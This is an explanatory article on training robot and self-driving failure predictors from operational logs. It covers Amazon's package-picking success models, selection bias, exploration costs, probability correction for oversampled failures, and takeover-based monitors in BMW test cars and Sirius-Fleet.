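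The predictor's inputs are features rather than the image itself. Features are measurements such as the height of the package, how flat its surface is, how many cups are on, and how well they line up with the surface. Others describe how many packages lie nearby and how high each one is compared with its neighbours.

The model is a set of boosted decision trees. Training adds one small tree at a time to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees. Each tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than three cups are on, and then adds a number to a running total. As in the earlier ReLU example, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts the total into a probability of success, so a total of 2.0 gives 0.88. If one more tree subtracts 0.5, the prediction falls to 0.82. The version that Amazon tested across its fleet averaged five such models, each with 799 to 2,236 trees.

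In its simplest form, the system ranks the packages by their best pick and then ranks the picks on each package. A motion planner checks the picks in order, and the robot executes the first one the arm can reach without hitting anything. If the top three picks score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 and the first would hit the conveyor wall, the planner checks the second. Checking every pick would take too long, so a good order saves time as well as reducing failed picks.

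### What wider and newer records changed

Li and colleagues compiled three training sets. The main one had about 395,000 picks near package centres. For the second, they replaced about 41,000 of these with picks spread over the whole package surface, though still more often near the centre. The third had about 230,000 older picks near package centres. Failures are rare in the logs, so the researchers included extra failures to bring their share to about 15% of each set.

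They tested the models on about 60,000 picks near the centre and 38,000 spread over the package. The table shows AUROC.

| Training data | Tested near the centre | Tested on spread picks |
|---|---|---|
| Older picks near the centre | 0.725 | 0.807 |
| Newer picks near the centre | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Newer picks, about a tenth of them spread | 0.758 | 0.848 |
| Newer picks near the centre, image only | 0.570 | 0.703 |

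Training on wider data raised the AUROC on spread picks from 0.802 to 0.848, well outside the margin of error. Both training sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. Performance near the centre didn't drop. Similarly, the home-trained network of Gupta and colleagues did at least as well on laboratory grasps as a lab-trained one.

Newer data raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.755 for picks near the centre but made no clear difference for spread picks. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the data being more recent, but the newer set was also about 70% larger, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. An extra 165,000 picks near the centre therefore did not measurably improve predictions for the rest of the package, whereas swapping in 41,000 spread picks clearly did.

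However, the test picks were distributed in the same way as the added training picks. The gain shows that a model can learn about edges once the robots have tried them, but it provides little evidence about untried actions.

### A test with seven million picks

The researchers then compared six ways of choosing picks on working robots, with about 1.16 million picks for each. "Uncovered first" means the robot starts with packages with nothing on top of them.

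| How the robot ranks packages | Position of picks | Failed picks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered first, then highest | near centre | 7.7% |
| Highest first | near centre | 7.8% |
| Uncovered first, then highest | spread | 9.4% |
| Uncovered first, then predicted success | near centre | 7.2% |
| Predicted success | near centre | 6.3% |
| Predicted success | spread | 6.9% |

Ranking by predicted success alone cut failures by about 19% compared with the first rule in the table. Li and colleagues suggest that the hand-written rules favoured tall, unstable packages, whereas the predictor balanced height against other factors.

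Using the predictor only to break ties lowered the failure rate by half a percentage point. A laboratory test with 1,000 picks per method would have missed this effect, because chance alone would typically produce a difference more than twice as large between two methods. With 1.16 million picks per method, the typical chance difference is about 0.035 points. The methods also ran during the same period, so a busy week or a new kind of packaging would have affected all of them.

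### A log contains only chosen actions

For each pile, Robin's system may consider dozens of picks, but the robot carries out only one. The pile then changes, so nobody learns whether the other picks would have succeeded. The records therefore include outcomes only for the picks the robot chose.

If the rule for choosing picks favours centres, the log will contain few edge picks, and most of those will come from cases where another package blocked the centre. Suppose edge picks succeed 95% of the time on isolated packages and 80% of the time in crowded piles. If the log has edge picks only from crowded piles, it would show a success rate of 80% for edge picks. A predictor could adjust for the number of neighbouring packages, but the log has no edge picks on isolated packages from which to estimate how large the adjustment should be. The log would be the same whatever the true rate for isolated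 packages was, as in the metal sphere example.

Retraining on new logs corrects overestimates of success better than underestimates. When the predictor overrates a kind of pick, the robot tries it, fails, and records the failure, as happened with grasps chosen by Pinto and Gupta's network. The robot avoids picks that the predictor underrates, so those errors can persist through millions of further picks.

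### The price of random picks

The usual remedy is to have the robot choose some actions at random. If engineers know how likely the robot was to choose each action it took, they can also reweight the log to estimate how a different rule for choosing actions would have performed. This can't account for actions the robot had no chance of choosing.

In Amazon's fleet test, spreading picks randomly over the package added about 17 failures per 1,000 picks under the hand-written rule, and about six when the robot ranked packages by predicted success. If a fleet making five million picks a day spread 1% of them this way under the hand-written rule, it would have about 850 extra failures a day and collect 50,000 random picks, more than the 41,000 that improved the Robin model.

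Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) found in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* that picking at random raised the failure rate more on other Amazon robots, which pick loose items such as bottles, books and toys. About 8% of the picks in the ordinary log failed, compared with about 19% in a small set of random picks. The random picks more often involved items that lay partly under others.

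A network trained on 8,461 of these random picks, though, predicted the outcomes of new random picks about as well as one trained on about 275,000 ordinary picks. Their AUROCs were 0.863 and 0.859, a negligible difference because the test contained only about 490 failures. Training on the ordinary picks first and the random ones afterwards gave 0.881. All three networks had already learned from 343,000 warehouse images without success labels, so they didn't have to learn what items look like from the random picks.

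The number of failures also understates the harm, because some failures are much worse than others. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed pick does little harm if the item stays undamaged in its container, since the robot can try again. A person may have to remove an item that falls on the floor, and a damaged item has to be replaced. Engineers could restrict random picks to sturdy items or make them in test workcells, but they would then learn less from the log about fragile items and real warehouses.

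Random picks add variety to the records only in the ways that engineers choose. Trying picks on every part of a cardboard box doesn't show how well the robot would handle a new kind of packaging.

### Correcting for the extra failures

Adding failures to a training set gives the model more examples of what goes wrong, but it also makes the model's predicted risks too high. Suppose 3% of production picks fail, so that 100,000 picks include 3,000 failures and 97,000 successes. To get a training set with 15% failures, engineers could keep all the failures and a random 17,000 of the successes, or about 17.5% of them.

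If a kind of pick has 100 failures and 100 successes in this training set, the model learns a failure risk of 0.50 for it. But those 100 successes are only 17.5% of the original number, about 571. In production, 100 out of 671 such picks fail, so the true risk is about 0.15.

The same correction works for any prediction, using odds, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success:

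corrected odds = predicted odds × [r / (1 − r)] / [s / (1 − s)]

Here r is the share of failures in production and s is their share in the training set. A predicted risk of 0.50 has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.0309 / 0.1765 gives 0.175, which converts back to a probability of 0.175 / 1.175, or 0.15. A predicted risk of 0.90 becomes 0.61.

The correction doesn't change the order of the predictions or Robin's choice of pick, but it matters when a robot uses a fixed threshold. Without the correction, a robot that rejects any pick with a predicted risk above 0.50 would reject picks that succeed 85% of the time.

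Engineers also need to know the failure rate in production, which can vary. Li and colleagues report a 98% success rate for the deployed system, or a 2% failure rate, but the best method in the fleet test failed on 6.3% of its picks. A predicted risk of 0.50 would mean a corrected risk of about 0.10 at a 2% failure rate and 0.28 at 6.3%. The formula also assumes that the training set contains representative samples of both failures and successes. If engineers had added mostly dropped boxes, the risks for boxes would still be too high after the correction.

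Giving failures more weight in the loss has the same effect as adding more of them. Wang and colleagues used a weighted loss because their log had 11 successes for every failure. If they had set the weights so that successes and failures had equal total weight, a predicted risk of 0.50 would correspond to an actual risk of about 0.08.

### Letting the predictor move the pick

The 2023 predictor could only rank the candidates it received. In the follow-up paper *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to improve a candidate by shifting or rotating the tool.

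The training data came from 1,000 real picks and slightly altered copies of each. The existing success predictor scored every original and copy, which gave nearly 28,000 examples. From these, the new model learned which adjustment turns a lower-scoring version into a higher-scoring one. The copies had no real outcomes, so the new model learned from the predictor's scores, including any mistakes in them.

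In a physical test, Li and colleagues made a million picks with each method. The share of packages that the robot failed to transfer fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, a reduction of about 20%. Chance would typically shift either figure by only about 0.015 percentage points, far too little to explain the improvement. The predictor's scores were evidently good enough to guide small adjustments to familiar picks.

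The researchers call the baseline heuristic because hand-written rules proposed its candidates, but it already ranked them with a learned predictor much like the one from 2023. The 20% is therefore an improvement over a system that already used learned ranking. The test took place in workcells built to resemble Amazon's operations, rather than in the production fleet. The robot also picked up several packages at once slightly more often, in 0.89% of cases instead of 0.84%. The predictor had learned only from missed picks, so its scores did not penalize picking up several packages.

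### Causes that the log doesn't record

Robin's predictor relies on the assumption that its features contain everything that affects success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and give an example of what is missing, the distribution of weight inside a package. Like the full and empty mugs, two boxes that look identical get the same prediction even if one has a heavy bottle loose at one end.

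The researchers found that a sizeable portion of failures had causes that the models' features did not capture, such as worn suction cups. They think these causes account for a larger share of failures near package centres, where fewer failures result from bad positions. This would explain why all their models did worse on picks near the centre than on more widely spread picks.

Hidden causes of failure limit the AUROC a predictor can reach. Suppose worn cups cause 40% of failures and affect all picks equally, and a predictor ranks every other failure perfectly. Its AUROC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80, and more training on the same features would not raise it.

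Li and colleagues propose using the predictor to find faulty hardware. If it predicts 40 failures in 1,000 picks on one arm and 90 occur, the cups probably need checking. The predictions must be calibrated for this to work, so engineers would first have to correct for the extra failures in the training data.

### Learning from drivers who take over

A missed package is easy to recognise as a failure, but in a self-driving car a person usually steps in before anything goes wrong, so researchers label the takeover as the failure. Kuhn's *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), a doctoral thesis written at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW, describes failure monitors that learn from takeovers during test drives. According to eeNews Europe's *Early warning system for self-driving cars*, the team analysed around 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene.

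The monitors predict whether a short sequence of driving will lead to a takeover. One uses the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turning, and was right 78.8% of the time. A second uses the car's planned path and reached 79.6%, and a third uses camera images and reached 85.1%. Combining their outputs raised accuracy to 89.1%. Seven seconds before a takeover, the combination still predicted over 86% of them, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of the other sequences.

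Those false alarms could be a nuisance on the road, where takeovers are rare. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a research van for 378 minutes in mixed traffic and recorded 30 takeovers. Of the 2,268 ten-second stretches in that time, then, 30 led to a takeover. A monitor that caught 86% of these and raised false alarms on 15% of the rest would give about 26 correct alarms and 336 false ones, nearly one a minute. Kuhn worked with different cars, though, and smoothing the alarms over time could reduce their number.

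A takeover is also not the same as a failure. Seegert and colleagues reviewed the logs of all 30 and sorted them into five groups:

- the driver prevented a likely accident or other serious hazard
- the car misbehaved briefly but would probably have recovered
- the car was about to break a traffic rule without endangering anyone
- the car had stopped safely and couldn't continue
- the car was driving safely and legally, and the driver was simply uneasy

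They attributed 20% of the takeovers to an overcautious driver. A monitor trained on takeovers therefore partly learns to predict when drivers get nervous. If nervous drivers often take over beside parked lorries, the monitor will predict trouble there even if the car passes them well.

The review can't settle every case, because a takeover ends the trial before anyone sees what the car would have done. An expert has to judge that from the recording. A driver can also miss a problem, and the sequence is then wrongly counted as a success. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that better self-driving software will probably make drivers less able to intervene when needed. If that happens, the labels could become less accurate as the software improves.

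TUM's monitors have the same limitation as the robots' success predictors. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* explains that the system can recognise a situation only if it has seen others like it before. Sharing recordings across the fleet helps because one car's takeover becomes a training example for all of them, but the first car to meet a new situation still has to rely on its driver.

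### Interventions in Sirius-Fleet

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, applied learning from interventions to robot arms. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, labels as a failure the part of a run just before a person steps in. A world model predicts how the scene will develop, and two monitors check these predictions. One is a classifier trained on the labelled runs, and the other scores novelty by the distance to the nearest cluster of earlier observations. Either monitor can call a person, who then decides whether to take control.

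The researchers tested the system over three rounds, on 10 real tasks and 12 simulated ones. People watched every run in the first round, but in the next two they watched only when a monitor alerted them. After each round, the researchers retrained the policy and updated the monitors. The policy's success rate without human help rose by 45% on the real tasks and 13% in simulation, and robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time.

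The researchers checked the monitors by having a person watch complete runs and comparing the person's interventions with the alarms. On five simulated tasks, the two monitors together agreed with the person between 45% and 99% of the time, and on every task they agreed more often than either did alone. Agreement was lowest on turning off a tap. This comparison measures how well the monitors match a person's judgement, which may be wrong.

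Once people watch only when the monitors alert them, the records become selective again. If the monitors miss a failure, nobody intervenes, and no label marks the steps that led to it. Sirius-Fleet also relaxes its novelty threshold as interventions become rarer, on the assumption that the policy is doing well. Interventions could also be rare because the monitors are missing failures. Having people also watch a random sample of runs would show which explanation is right, but it would take more of their time.

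Liu and colleagues ran the real-robot tests in a laboratory with one type of arm, although they call the rounds "deployment". Only five people supervised the robots, and the tasks were slow enough for a person to correct most errors by remote control. The results show that a robot can learn from interventions, but they do not show how the method would perform over months of commercial work.

### What companies don't publish

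Companies hold most of the records that could answer such questions. A success rate of 98% over 200 million packages means about four million failed picks. Li and colleagues describe some of the causes, but they don't break the failures down by type of package or report how well the predictor worked on new kinds of packaging. They also report AUROC without checking calibration, so outsiders can't tell whether a score of 0.95 meant 95% success, even after correcting for the extra failures.

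California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report takeovers. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed more than 2,500 takeovers from the 2021 public reports and found many descriptions ambiguous, because companies gave different amounts of detail. Written descriptions also lack the sensor recordings that a monitor would need to learn from, which is why Kuhn's work depended on access to BMW's test cars.

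Selective publication may make the results look better than they are. Amazon's researchers reported predictors that improved on the existing system, but a company has little reason to publish one that failed in a warehouse. To estimate how often predictors fail, outsiders would need the results of every version a company tried, including the abandoned ones.
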